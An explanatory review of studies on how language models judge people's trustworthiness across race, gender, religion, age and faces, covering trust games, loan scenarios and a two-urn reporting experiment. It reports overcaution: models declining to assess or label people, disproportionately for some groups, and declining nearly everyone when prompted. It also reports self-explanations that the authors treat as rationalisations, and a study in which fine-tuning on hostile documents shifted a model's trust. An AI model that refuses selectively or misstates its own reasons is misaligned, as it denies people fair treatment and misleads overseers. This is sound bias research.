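Yan and colleagues wanted to know what return a model predicts without any evidence. A single answer may depend heavily on the prompt's wording and examples, so they asked repeatedly. They gave the model five past exchanges, and it predicted what fraction the responder would return next time. A program used that prediction to generate five new exchanges, which replaced the previous five, and the cycle continued for 30 rounds.

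Five exchanges are weak evidence, so each prediction moves slightly from the evidence towards the model's prior expectation. The values where the predictions settle over repeated rounds therefore reveal that expectation. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the prediction and the prior expectation, a gap of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.006 after 20 rounds. Yan and colleagues started from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, and the predictions usually settled within 20 rounds, whatever the starting value.

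The researchers tested 20 models this way. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the results of real games, while some others, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, predicted that people would return less money than they actually do.

### The equation for warmth and competence

Yan and colleagues next gave the sender a personality and repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1. They wrote four descriptions that combined high or low warmth with high or low competence. The person high in both, for example, was a celebrated expert known for kindness and for mentoring others. A regression on the results gave this equation:

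*r* = 0.184 + 0.161*W* + 0.017*C* + 0.086*WC*

*W* is 1 for a warm sender and 0 for a cold one, and *C* does the same for competence. The last term applies only when the sender is both warm and competent. For a cold but competent sender, *r* = 0.184 + 0.017 = 0.201. For a sender who is both warm and competent, *r* = 0.184 + 0.161 + 0.017 + 0.086 = 0.448. If each sender gives the full $10, the responder receives $30, and these are the amounts that come back:

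| Sender | Return ratio | Money back from $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and incompetent | 0.184 | $5.52 |
| Cold but competent | 0.201 | $6.03 |
| Warm but incompetent | 0.345 | $10.35 |
| Warm and competent | 0.448 | $13.44 |

A competent but cold sender loses almost $4, while a competent and warm one gains more than $3. Competence adds only about 50 cents on its own, but about $3 when the sender is also warm. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) notes a similar pattern in people, who tend to put more weight on warmth when they judge others.

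Yan and colleagues also tested the equation on more realistic senders, using occupations, such as a doctor, and public figures. GPT-4.1 first rated each one's warmth and competence from 0 to 1. It gave Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, for which the equation predicts a return ratio of about 0.30. For Mahatma Gandhi, rated 0.95 and 0.90, it predicts about 0.43. The researchers then measured the return ratios separately by repeated prompting and found a range of 0.298 to 0.447. The equation accounted for 81% of the variation between personas (*R*² = 0.81).

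That is a close fit for an equation based on four invented people. But GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the returns. The fit therefore shows that the model is consistent with itself, but provides little evidence about whether people would treat these senders the same way.

### From personas to marginalised groups

None of the personas was described as a member of a marginalised group, so applying the equation to stereotypes of such groups is an extrapolation. GPT-3.5's cluster of homeless, disabled, Black and Native American people has a competence score of 2.22 and a warmth score of 2.68, or 0.305 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. With these scores, the equation gives a return ratio of about 0.27, compared with about 0.36 for GPT-3.5's cluster of educated, professional and middle-class people. On $10 sent, the first group would get back about $8.03 and the second about $10.91.

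This calculation is an inference, and nobody has measured the result. It combines ratings from one model with an equation from another, and it assumes that a group label has the same effect as a description of an individual. Yan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that the warm sender actively cared for others. A label such as "disabled" gives no information about conduct, and a model with safety training might respond to it with extra generosity. The regional choices that Di and colleagues studied are another reason for caution, since they seemed to follow wealth more than warmth.

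The sender has already taken the risk by the time the responder acts, so the amount returned doesn't directly measure belief in the sender's honesty, although Yan and colleagues speak of trust in the personas. A responder who thinks the sender is honest may still return nothing because they dislike the sender or feel that a billionaire doesn't need the money. The prompts in the first experiment also asked GPT-4.1 to predict what a responder would do, and the researchers treated the model as a stand-in for an average person. A low return could therefore reflect a prediction that other people will treat the sender badly.

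A trust game measures a model's trust better when the model plays the sender, because the sender's money is at stake, as a lender's is. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 played this role. The model sent $0.55 more when told the other player was a woman, and $0.21 less when told the other player was a man, than when the game didn't mention gender.

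*Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) describes a design that also covers race, with titles and surnames that signal two genders and five races. The design needs many names per group because, with only one, a difference between surnames could look like a racial gap. In one set of games between the same white male investor and Black women, the average outcome ranged from 4.52 to 5.13 depending on the woman's surname.

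### Changing what a model reads about a group

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether training text can change how much a model sends. They further trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, each on more than 12,000 invented documents about people who use AI chatbots. The sets of documents described the same tasks and settings, but in one set most users wanted to help others and in another most wanted to exploit them. The copies then played the trust game as senders with $10.

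In one condition, the model received a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned generous amounts. The copy trained on the favourable documents sent about $8.60, whether the prompt called that player a person or an AI-assistant user. The copy trained on the hostile documents sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70, about half as much, to an AI-assistant user with the same record.

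When Kumar and colleagues asked how much an AI-assistant user with this record would return, the two copies of the model both predicted about $15 on $10 sent. The hostile documents had therefore reduced the amount the model would send but not the return it predicted, a difference that an audit of predictions alone would have missed.

The copy trained on hostile documents also directed its distrust at people. It sent 8 cents to a person with a record of exploitation and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In ordinary conversations, it attributed bad intentions to users in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

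When they had no record to go on, both copies sent more to strangers than the original Qwen model did, even though the one trained on hostile documents scored low on a trust questionnaire. The pattern was simpler when the researchers repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo 3.1. The original model sent strangers $2.30, the copy trained on favourable documents sent $3.40, and the copy trained on hostile documents sent $1.10.

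This is causal evidence, which the studies of dialect and training corpora lack, because the researchers changed the training text and the model's trust changed with it. However, chatbot users are not a marginalised group, and thousands of documents with one consistent message are a much stronger influence than scattered stereotypes on the web. Kumar and colleagues found that the model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when hostile documents made up only 1% of the training text, but that test did not measure whether so small a share also changes how much money the model sends.

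### Judging trustworthiness from faces

A model can also form an impression of someone's character from a photograph. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. The experiments used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had adjusted, step by step, to look more or less trustworthy or competent to people. Impressions based on faces have little or no connection with a person's real character.

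GPT-4o had to choose between two versions of a face. The table shows how often it chose the one that people would be expected to choose, where 50% is chance. The columns show how much the two faces differed, in standard deviations (SD) of the features that drive people's impressions.

| Question | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more or less trustworthy? | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
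| Who is more likely to be a serious criminal? | 68.7% | 91.1% | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Who is more or less competent? | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Whom should we hire or trust with money? | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |

Lehr and colleagues report effect sizes as odds. For trustworthiness, a split of 72.7% to 27.3% gives odds of 2.66 to 1, which they class as medium. The odds for competence were 7.2 to 1, a large effect. When the two faces were similar, GPT-4o's choices about trustworthiness were no better than chance. In 66% of trials, it also judged the monkey that people found nicer to be more trustworthy, which makes it unlikely that the model was just recalling labelled pictures of human faces.

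Newer models did no better. On competence, GPT-5 chose the expected face in 94.3% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 95.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89.0%. When asked whom to hire or trust with money, GPT-5 chose the expected face in 97.0% of trials, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o. All three newer models are reasoning models, so reasoning did not remove this bias, although it removed much of the racial bias in some word association tests. Lehr and colleagues suggest that developers' safeguards cover well-known problems such as racial and gender bias but do not extend to faces. They tested trustworthiness only on GPT-4o, so the evidence for the newer models concerns competence.

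The experiments probably overstate how much a face would matter in practice. The models had to choose based on faces alone and were told to rely on their instincts when uncertain, whereas a real application would also include a work history. To check whether the forced choice caused the bias, Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o rate some of the faces one at a time for competence, and the bias remained.

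They did not compare faces of different races, but they suggest ethnicity as a subject for future research. Their evidence on gender is indirect. Faces that people find more competent also look more masculine, so a model that prefers competent-looking faces may favour men even if gender is never mentioned.

The source of the bias is also uncertain. Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from descriptions by writers who were influenced by people's faces, but they can't rule out labelled pictures. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) gives some support to labelled pictures as a source. It found that among CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text, those trained on the largest dataset had the most human-like impressions of faces for most traits.

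## Five trust decisions: models compared with people

A trust game reduces trust to money passing between strangers, but outside the laboratory people trust each other with particular tasks. Lerman and Dover tested five language models on five such tasks and gave the same situations to about a thousand people for comparison.

In one scenario, an employee rates a senior manager. In the others, someone sets the size of a loan to a small business owner, decides how much to donate to the founder of a non-profit, considers joining a trip run by a guide, or considers leaving children with a babysitter. These roles call for different qualities. Parents might forgive a babysitter who can't cook but not one who lies about where the children were. A group crossing a glacier mainly needs a guide who knows the route.

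### Separating conduct from identity

Lerman and Dover set competence, benevolence and integrity each to high or low, giving eight profiles, and also varied the person's age, gender and religion. The models made 43,200 simulated decisions in total. If these were spread evenly, each model made 1,728 decisions in each scenario, or 216 for each profile.

A regression then estimates how much each feature changes the decision. For a design like this one, it has roughly this form:

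*T* = *a* + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*I* + *g*₁*M* + (similar terms for age and religion) + error

*T* is the outcome, such as a loan in dollars. *C*, *B* and *I* are 1 when the person's competence, benevolence or integrity is high and 0 when it is low, and *M* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The coefficient *g*₁ is the difference in *T* between a man and a woman whose descriptions are otherwise the same. When every profile appears equally often with men and with women, *g*₁ is the men's average minus the women's. If a model lends men $45,000 on average and women $40,000 (invented numbers), *g*₁ is $5,000, and differences in honesty or skill can't explain the gap.

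An average can still hide which borrowers a bias affects. Suppose a model lends the same amount to honest men and honest women, but lends dishonest women $10,000 less than dishonest men. If half the borrowers are honest, *g*₁ is again $5,000. The model would appear to favour men in general, although it only penalises them less for dishonesty. Adding a term for *M* times *I* to the equation would show this.

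### Separate qualities and general impressions

Both models and people gave better outcomes to those described as having high competence and integrity. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that ignored honesty would be useless for lending decisions. But the test was easy, because the descriptions stated the person's good or bad qualities. With a real loan file, somebody has to infer the applicant's honesty from bank statements and perhaps a reference.

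The models responded to these qualities more strongly and more consistently than people did. People showed a larger halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of the other qualities. For example, if two borrowers have behaved equally honestly but one is much better at running a business, a judge with a strong halo effect rates the skilled borrower as more honest. *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), Hebrew University's statement about the study, compares the models' approach to scoring each quality in its own spreadsheet column.

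The models' approach is closer to the theory of Mayer and colleagues, in which the three qualities can vary separately. One possible reason is that the models' training data included the theory. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, warns that models may recognise well-known questionnaires from their training data and reproduce the expected pattern. Mayer and colleagues published their theory in 1995, so a model could have learned from textbooks that ability and integrity are different. The people in the study had probably never heard of the theory. However, models do not always add the qualities up separately. The equation for GPT-4.1's returns in the trust game included a bonus for being both warm and competent.

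A model's strong, consistent response to stated qualities isn't clearly an advantage. It prevents a dishonest borrower from benefiting from charm, but it may also reward applicants for describing themselves as honest.

### Gender, religion and age

The clearest demographic effects appeared in the two scenarios about money. Most of the models suggested lending about $5,000 more to a man than to an otherwise identical woman. For Jewish applicants, the advantage ranged from roughly $2,000 to $14,000. Older applicants usually fared better too, although Hebrew University notes that the opposite sometimes happened.

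The regression treats one religion as the baseline, and each coefficient for religion estimates how far another religion differs from it. An advantage of $14,000 for Jewish applicants therefore doesn't mean that the model penalised every other religion equally, or that it penalised any particular one.

The models did not consistently trust marginalised groups less. They favoured male borrowers over female ones, but Jews, a religious minority almost everywhere, received more. Older people usually did better too, although they often face discrimination when they look for work. The result for gender also depended on the task. When GPT-4 played the sender in a trust game, it sent slightly more to women.

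A larger loan is also not proof of a good reputation. An old antisemitic stereotype portrays Jews as rich, clever with money and greedy. A model that had absorbed it might lend a Jewish applicant more because the stereotype implies the loan will be repaid, but the supposed greed could hurt the same applicant in a scenario about benevolence. In the stereotype content model, this stereotype falls in the competent but cold quadrant, where the typical emotion is envy. The loan figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simple expectation that Jewish borrowers are honest.

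The study did not include race, or indirect cues such as dialect, among its variables, so it can't confirm or contradict the findings about African American English or the tests that use names to signal a borrower's race. This limits what it can add to a debate largely about race. It does show that a model can treat people differently by gender or religion when their conduct is the same, and that the difference can amount to thousands of dollars.

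### Rating a senior manager

Demographics had little effect on ratings of a senior manager, the scenario closest to ordinary working life. This might somewhat reassure a company that uses a model to summarise how staff feel about their bosses.

However, this result covers only a small part of what happens at work. The employee in this scenario judges someone more powerful, but most decisions that damage careers involve a manager or recruiter judging someone with less power. The person described also already holds a senior post, which could outweigh a stereotype about competence because somebody has evidently promoted them. A model might rate a female manager fairly and still be reluctant to recommend a woman for the job.

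The type of answer may also matter. A rating has a fixed top and bottom, and models often use only a narrow part of the scale. Lin gives the example of moral judgements that all fall within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. A dollar amount leaves much more room for a small preference to show. The contrast between the manager and the borrower could therefore come as much from the type of answer as from the difference between work and finance. Asking the models to set the manager's bonus would help separate the two explanations.

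### Whether models are more biased than people

In Hebrew University's statement, Dover describes the models' biases as "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than people's. The first two claims are easier to defend than the third.

The two samples differ greatly in size, and this affects which biases a statistical test can detect. Suppose that each of the thousand people judged one case and that they were spread evenly over the scenarios. About 100 people would then have judged a male borrower and 100 a female one, compared with 864 decisions of each kind from a single model. Suppose also that loans vary with a standard deviation of $20,000 after the regression has accounted for everything else. The standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* decisions is

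SE = 20,000 × √(2/*n*)

This gives a standard error of about $2,830 for the people and $960 for the model. A difference has to be nearly twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so the threshold is about $5,500 for people and $1,900 for the model. If both favoured men by exactly $5,000, only the model's bias would be significant. The standard deviation here is invented, but the problem is general. To show that models are more biased than people, a researcher has to test the difference between the two biases directly, because finding one significant and the other not significant is no evidence that they differ.

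The figure of 43,200 also overstates the amount of evidence. Lin points out that repeated answers from one model all come from the same network and training, so they are not like answers from different people. Treating them as separate participants makes the results look more certain than they are. In the extreme case, a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so a thousand runs of the same prompt give essentially the same answer each time.

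The average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth because their errors partly cancel out. In an experiment Lin cites, simulated people failed to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" because their errors were not independent. Many runs can establish precisely what one model does with one prompt, but for claims about AI in general, the sample size is closer to five, the number of models, than to 43,200.

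Comparing one model with the average of many people can make the model look more biased than individuals when it is less so. Suppose half of all human lenders favour men by $5,000 and the other half favour women by $5,000. Every lender is biased, but their average bias is zero. A model that always favours men by $3,000 would look more biased than people in the study, although it is less biased than any individual lender. This is a practical problem because Lerman and Dover found that models are more consistent than people, and inconsistent human biases tend to cancel out in an average.

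The average does matter to borrowers, though. A woman whom one lender treats unfairly can try another, who may favour women. If most banks used the same model, she would meet the same bias at most of them. A consistent bias of $3,000 could then do more harm than larger biases that vary from lender to lender. The models in the study had different biases, and sometimes one rewarded a trait that another penalised, so the harm would depend on which model the banks chose.

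### Questions in the same session

Lerman and Dover measured trustworthiness and trust in the same session. A model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so a model that has just written that a borrower has high integrity is likely to follow with a generous loan. Lin argues that this kind of consistency can come from the way models generate text and may not reflect a stable underlying judgement. Bai and colleagues' test of whether word associations predict decisions has the same weakness.

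People also like to appear consistent, so the problem probably affects both people and models, though not necessarily to the same extent. It mainly weakens the finding that judgements of trustworthiness predict trust. The demographic results are safer, because the questions came in the same order for male and female borrowers. But a bank would not usually ask for a character assessment before asking about the loan. Asking for the assessment first might focus the model on conduct and reduce the effect of religion, or it might bring out a stereotype that would otherwise have had little effect. Asking about the loan in a fresh session would show which of these happens.

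Wording can matter even more than order. Lin describes research on moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A $5,000 gap is a property of a model only if it remains after changes like that.

Chance also affects the results. With five models, five scenarios and at least one coefficient each for age, gender and religion, there are at least 75 demographic effects to estimate. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of these would appear significant even if no model had any bias. The preference for male borrowers recurred in most of the models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but an effect that appears in only one model and one scenario could easily be.

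### What a model infers from a label

Changing one detail in a description can change what a model infers about the rest of the person, even when the other details stay the same. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. The 991 people who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose, but in the model's answers, purchases first increased with the price and then fell.

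To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt had left out. When they raised only the current price, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products.

A borrower's age could work the same way. A model may associate a 60-year-old business owner, more than a 30-year-old, with long experience, a larger house or more savings, even if the description mentions none of these. It might then lend the older owner more because the loan appears less risky, even if it rates both owners as equally honest. Mayer and colleagues make the same distinction between trust and the risk of the situation. An association between men and greater property ownership could likewise produce part of the $5,000 gap.

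If a woman is lent $5,000 less because the model assumed she had smaller savings, with no evidence for this in the prompt, she has still lost the money because of her gender. The experiment measures that loss well, but it is less suited to showing that the model judged her less trustworthy.

Every description could state the person's savings, income and credit history. If the gap then disappeared, it probably came from the model's assumptions about finances. Gui and Toubia found that adding details about the shopper improved their results but didn't fully solve the problem. They also warn that details in a prompt can receive more attention than they would in real life. Telling the model how the experiment was designed worked better, but that would defeat the purpose of a bias test, since a bank using a model to set loans has no experiment to disclose.

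### Why the results can't be traced to training data

Lerman and Dover changed the descriptions but not the models, so their results can't show how a model came to respond to a label as it did.

The same coefficient could come from different kinds of training text or from later training. The preference for male borrowers might come from stories in which successful business owners are usually men, or from accurate reports that men have received larger loans. The advantage for Jewish applicants might come from the stereotype about wealth, from favourable writing about Jewish people, or from later training against antisemitism that made the model unusually generous to them. Later training can shift a bias considerably, as it did in Sun and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.

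Comparing the five models doesn't settle the matter either, because they differ in pretraining data, size and later training. If one model favours older borrowers and another doesn't, any of these differences could explain it.

Kumar and colleagues' method of training copies of an open model on contrasting documents could test at least part of the explanation. Researchers could train the copies on business stories that are identical except for the owner's gender or religion, then ask each copy to set the same loans. If the gap between male and female borrowers varied with the stories, that would show that text about business owners can cause such a gap, though not necessarily that it did so in the five models that Lerman and Dover tested.

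## The two-urn experiment: whose reports a model ignores

A loan shows what a model would give a person, but not how much the model relies on what that person reports. Reliance is harder to test because nobody knows exactly how much weight most real statements deserve. Arnold and colleagues avoided this problem by using a guessing game whose right answer can be calculated with probability theory.

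The game has two urns. The red urn contains mostly red chips, and the blue urn contains mostly blue chips, in the same proportion. A program picks one urn, and the model sees a chip drawn from it and the odds that the program picked the red urn. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The model can't check this report but must decide how much the report should change its estimate of which urn the program picked.

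### What a report is worth

Let *p* be the share of red chips in the red urn and *q* the reporter's reliability, meaning the probability that they report the true colour. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.8. If the program picked the red urn, a report of "red" can come about in two ways:

- The chip is red and the reporter tells the truth, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The chip is blue and the reporter gets it wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

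Together these give 0.62. For the blue urn, the same steps give 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If both urns were equally likely at first, the probability of the red urn after the report is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38), or 62%. If the model had seen a red chip itself, the probability would have been 70%.

The general formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. On this scale each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount, whatever the starting belief. A red report adds

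ℓ(*q*) = log { [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)] }

In the example, the report adds log(0.62/0.38), about 0.49, and the model's own chip adds log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The report therefore counts for a little over half as much as the model's own chip.

When *q* is 0.5, a red report is equally likely from either urn, so the logarithm is zero and belief stays at 50%. A reporter known to always lie (*q* = 0) would be more useful, because the model could reverse every report and learn as much as from its own chip.

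### Declining to assess and distrusting

The models gave their estimate of *q* in a separate step, before combining the report with their own chip. The simulated reporters told the truth 80% of the time, but the models were not given this figure. Arnold and colleagues say that a model "declines" to assess a reporter when it gives a reliability of exactly 0.5.

The paper treats declining (answering 0.5) as different from distrust, and the pattern of answers supports this. If 0.5 were just the most distrustful answer on a continuous scale, some answers should fall slightly above it, but at most 1.4% of sessions in any configuration (a model at a particular setting) gave a value between 0.5 and 0.6.

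The prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which could have encouraged models to use it as a label. When the researchers removed the definition, models declined less often, but they still answered exactly 0.5 in 11.7% of sessions. The racial gap also remained, at 27% for Black reporters and 3% for white ones.

Declining costs a reporter more when the model would otherwise have trusted them. If π is the decline rate and *d* is the average reliability the model gives when it does assess the reporter, then

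overall reliability = (1 − π)*d* + π × ½ = *d* − π(*d* − ½)

The last term, π(*d* − ½), is the loss caused by declining. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust when assessed | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Decline rate | 50% | 10% |
| Loss from declining | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Overall reliability | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Auditors who looked only at assessed reporters would conclude that the model slightly favours group A. Averaging over all reporters would reveal group A's disadvantage here, but this method would not always work. If the model declined group A about 21% of the time, both groups would have an overall reliability of 0.77 and would appear to be treated equally.

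### What the models did

The experiment used 22 descriptions of the reporter. One was "another participant". Four added an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, and nine used a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality. The other eight combined race (Black or white), gender (male or female) and role (professor or elementary-school pupil).

Arnold and colleagues tested ten configurations of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 sessions for each description, for a total of 6,600 sessions in English. The urns, chips and reports were the same for every configuration. The table pools the five descriptions that included the word "Black" and the five that included "white". "Low" and "high" refer to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

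| Configuration | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white | Overall gap (Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
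| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, doesn't fit the table because a safety layer blocked 54% of its sessions before the model answered. The layer blocked 66% of sessions with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one.

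The strongest evidence of bias comes from Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models. At high effort it ignored the reports of 69 of 150 Black reporters and 13 of 150 white ones, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Overall, it treated Black reporters as 0.69 reliable and white ones as 0.78. With 70% red chips and even starting odds, a red report would then move its belief to about 58% on average for a Black reporter and 61% for a white one. The gap between these averages is small, but they include all the sessions in which Luna gave the Black reporter's chip no weight.

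Luna's results also show how equal averages can hide unequal treatment. Luna declined the Black male professor 27% of the time and the white male professor 10% of the time, yet both had an overall reliability of 0.77.

The other models don't show a general tendency to ignore Black reporters. Terra declined white reporters more often, Opus never declined anyone, and Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant racial difference in declining when the descriptions were combined. In five of the nine configurations in the table, Black reporters had slightly higher overall reliability.

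The contrast between schoolboys is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. The rates of 77% for a Black boy and 17% for a white boy come from 23 of 30 sessions and 5 of 30, and chance has often widened a contrast that researchers single out from many. In a separate set of twelve-round games, Luna declined Black pupils in 55% of first rounds and white pupils in 20%, a smaller but still large gap.

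Declining also varied a lot between sessions with the same description. The urns, chips and odds explained only 1.7% of this variation. Most of the rest must be randomness in the models' answers, so whether a model heeded a particular reporter depended partly on chance. Arnold and colleagues attribute almost all of the rest to the description, but a description can't explain differences between sessions that share it.

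### How missing answers distort other research

Models that fail to answer more often for some people than for others can also mislead researchers who use them to collect data. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, then compared its answers with the voters' self-reported race. When Haiku gave a usable answer, it was right 89.3% of the time, the highest accuracy of any tool they tested, but it labelled only about half the voters.

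It left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of white voters unlabelled, compared with 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. A researcher who counted only its labels would conclude that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

Some of these non-answers were refusals, and others were answers of "Unknown", which Haiku gave disproportionately often for older Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels exaggerated the difference by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues calculated that 4.4 of those extra years came from Haiku leaving some voters unlabelled, and the rest from wrong labels. Adjusting the labelled voters to the right racial proportions couldn't fix this, because the missing Black voters were not a random sample of Black voters.

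It may have been reasonable for Haiku not to guess some strangers' race from their names. The distortion comes from treating the people it did label as representative of everyone else. An audit that drops declined reports has the same flaw.

### Reasoning effort and particular words

Luna's racial gap in declining widened with more reasoning, from 21 percentage points at low effort to 39 at high effort in a regression on the eight combined descriptions. In Apsel and Jones's word association tests, by contrast, reasoning reduced racial bias in some models.

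Arnold and colleagues state more broadly that models decline more often with more reasoning effort, but their figures don't support this. Across all 22 descriptions, Sonnet's decline rate rose from 8% to 23%, but Terra's fell from 39% to 33%. Luna's barely moved, from 31% to 30%, although extra reasoning changed whom it declined.

Models declined reports more often when the reporter was described with a trivial detail (left-handed, tall or late) than when the reporter had no description. In Luna, mentioning race usually added to this effect. At high effort, the single race or nationality word with the highest decline rate was "Indigenous", at 67%.

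The reasons models gave for declining varied more with the word used for a group than with the group itself. When Luna declined a Black reporter at high effort, 65% of its explanations mentioned identity, compared with 3% for an Indigenous reporter. Arnold and colleagues then ran the four OpenAI configurations in Spanish for another 2,760 sessions. When models declined a reporter described as *negro*, the usual translation of "Black", their explanations never mentioned that identity. They mentioned it in 70% of declines for *afrodescendiente* (of African descent) and 37% for *indígena*.

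*Negro* is also the everyday Spanish word for the colour black, so a model may not always treat it as a racial term. Sun and colleagues offered a similar explanation for how Llama 3 handled "black" in word associations.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that alignment has taught models to protect words instead of groups. This fits the models' explanations but may not account for why they declined, since Luna declined Indigenous reporters very often but hardly ever mentioned their identity. The researchers also think the explanations are rationalisations, because models gave much the same reason for very different numbers. For example, Luna wrote that it had no independent information about a Black professor's honesty and gave 0.5, while Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant and gave 0.9.

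### Warnings, instructions and scoring

A developer who noticed the gap might start by changing the prompt. Arnold and colleagues tried two changes on Luna at low effort.

The first was a warning that the participant's reports were not always accurate. Luna trusted the reporters it assessed slightly less, at 0.77 instead of 0.83. But it declined to assess Black reporters 72% of the time, up from 34%, and white reporters 37% of the time, up from 13%, widening the gap from 21 to 35 points. The second was an instruction to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the person like any other participant. Luna then declined between 63% and 93% of the time for every group, including reporters without a description.

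*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reports a comparable failure on questions where the correct answer depends on a real difference between groups. Prompting models to correct their own bias made them worse at these questions and sometimes led them to abandon correct answers.

Arnold and colleagues had more success with a scoring system. They extended the game to twelve rounds with the same reporter and scored the reliability that the model stated in each round:

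score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. A model gets the highest average score by stating the reporter's true reliability. For a reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time, always stating 0.8 averages 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84. Always stating 1 averages 0.80, and always stating 0.5 scores 0.75 every time.

Scoring without feedback mostly backfired. When Luna never learned whether the reports were true, it declined 97% to 100% of reporters in the first round and stayed at 0.5 throughout. The scoring formula may explain this, since 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75, while a confident mistake could score zero. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters, but Haiku declined only 10% to 27%, down from 50% to 90% without scoring.

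Revealing the reporter's actual chip after each round made the difference. Luna still began near 0.5, but its trust in Black and white reporters with identical records rose together, from 0.51 to 0.76. The increase followed Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record:

estimated reliability = (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

This rule gives 0.5 before any reports and roughly 0.75 after 11 reports, of which about 80% are true. By this rule, 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for a complete stranger. The unfairness in the single-round game came from applying it to some strangers more than others.

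Opus reached a similar result from the opposite direction. Its trust started at 0.90 for the Black reporter and 0.82 for the white reporter, then fell for both as the record grew.

The racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations tested, according to the paper's abstract, or in all five, according to its results section. Either way, the models learned to judge reporters by their records, but this did little for someone with no record yet. In the first round, Luna, Terra and Sonnet treated people equally mainly by declining 80% to 100% of them.

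### Correction for prejudice or prejudice itself

Arnold and colleagues see the declines as a side effect of correcting models for prejudice. A model trained not to use race could ignore the description and still use the report, but ignoring both is simpler and cannot produce an openly racist judgement.

The researchers' best evidence is that Luna declined Black reporters more often but trusted them slightly more when it assessed them. Simple prejudice would probably have led to both more declines and lower trust scores. The higher trust could be misleading if Luna had declined the Black reporters it would have scored low. To check, the researchers removed either the highest or the lowest scores of white reporters until the groups had equal decline rates. In both cases, Luna at high effort still trusted Black reporters more, by between 0.010 and 0.092. Opus declined no one and showed a similar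 advantage for Black reporters.

Research on refusals makes the explanation more plausible. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) sent models 32,800 requests for harmful text that differed only in the group named. The models generally refused more often when the target was a marginalised group, such as transgender people, than when it was a majority group, such as men. Refusing to write an insult protects its target, but the same caution is harmful if models apply it to anything that mentions the group.

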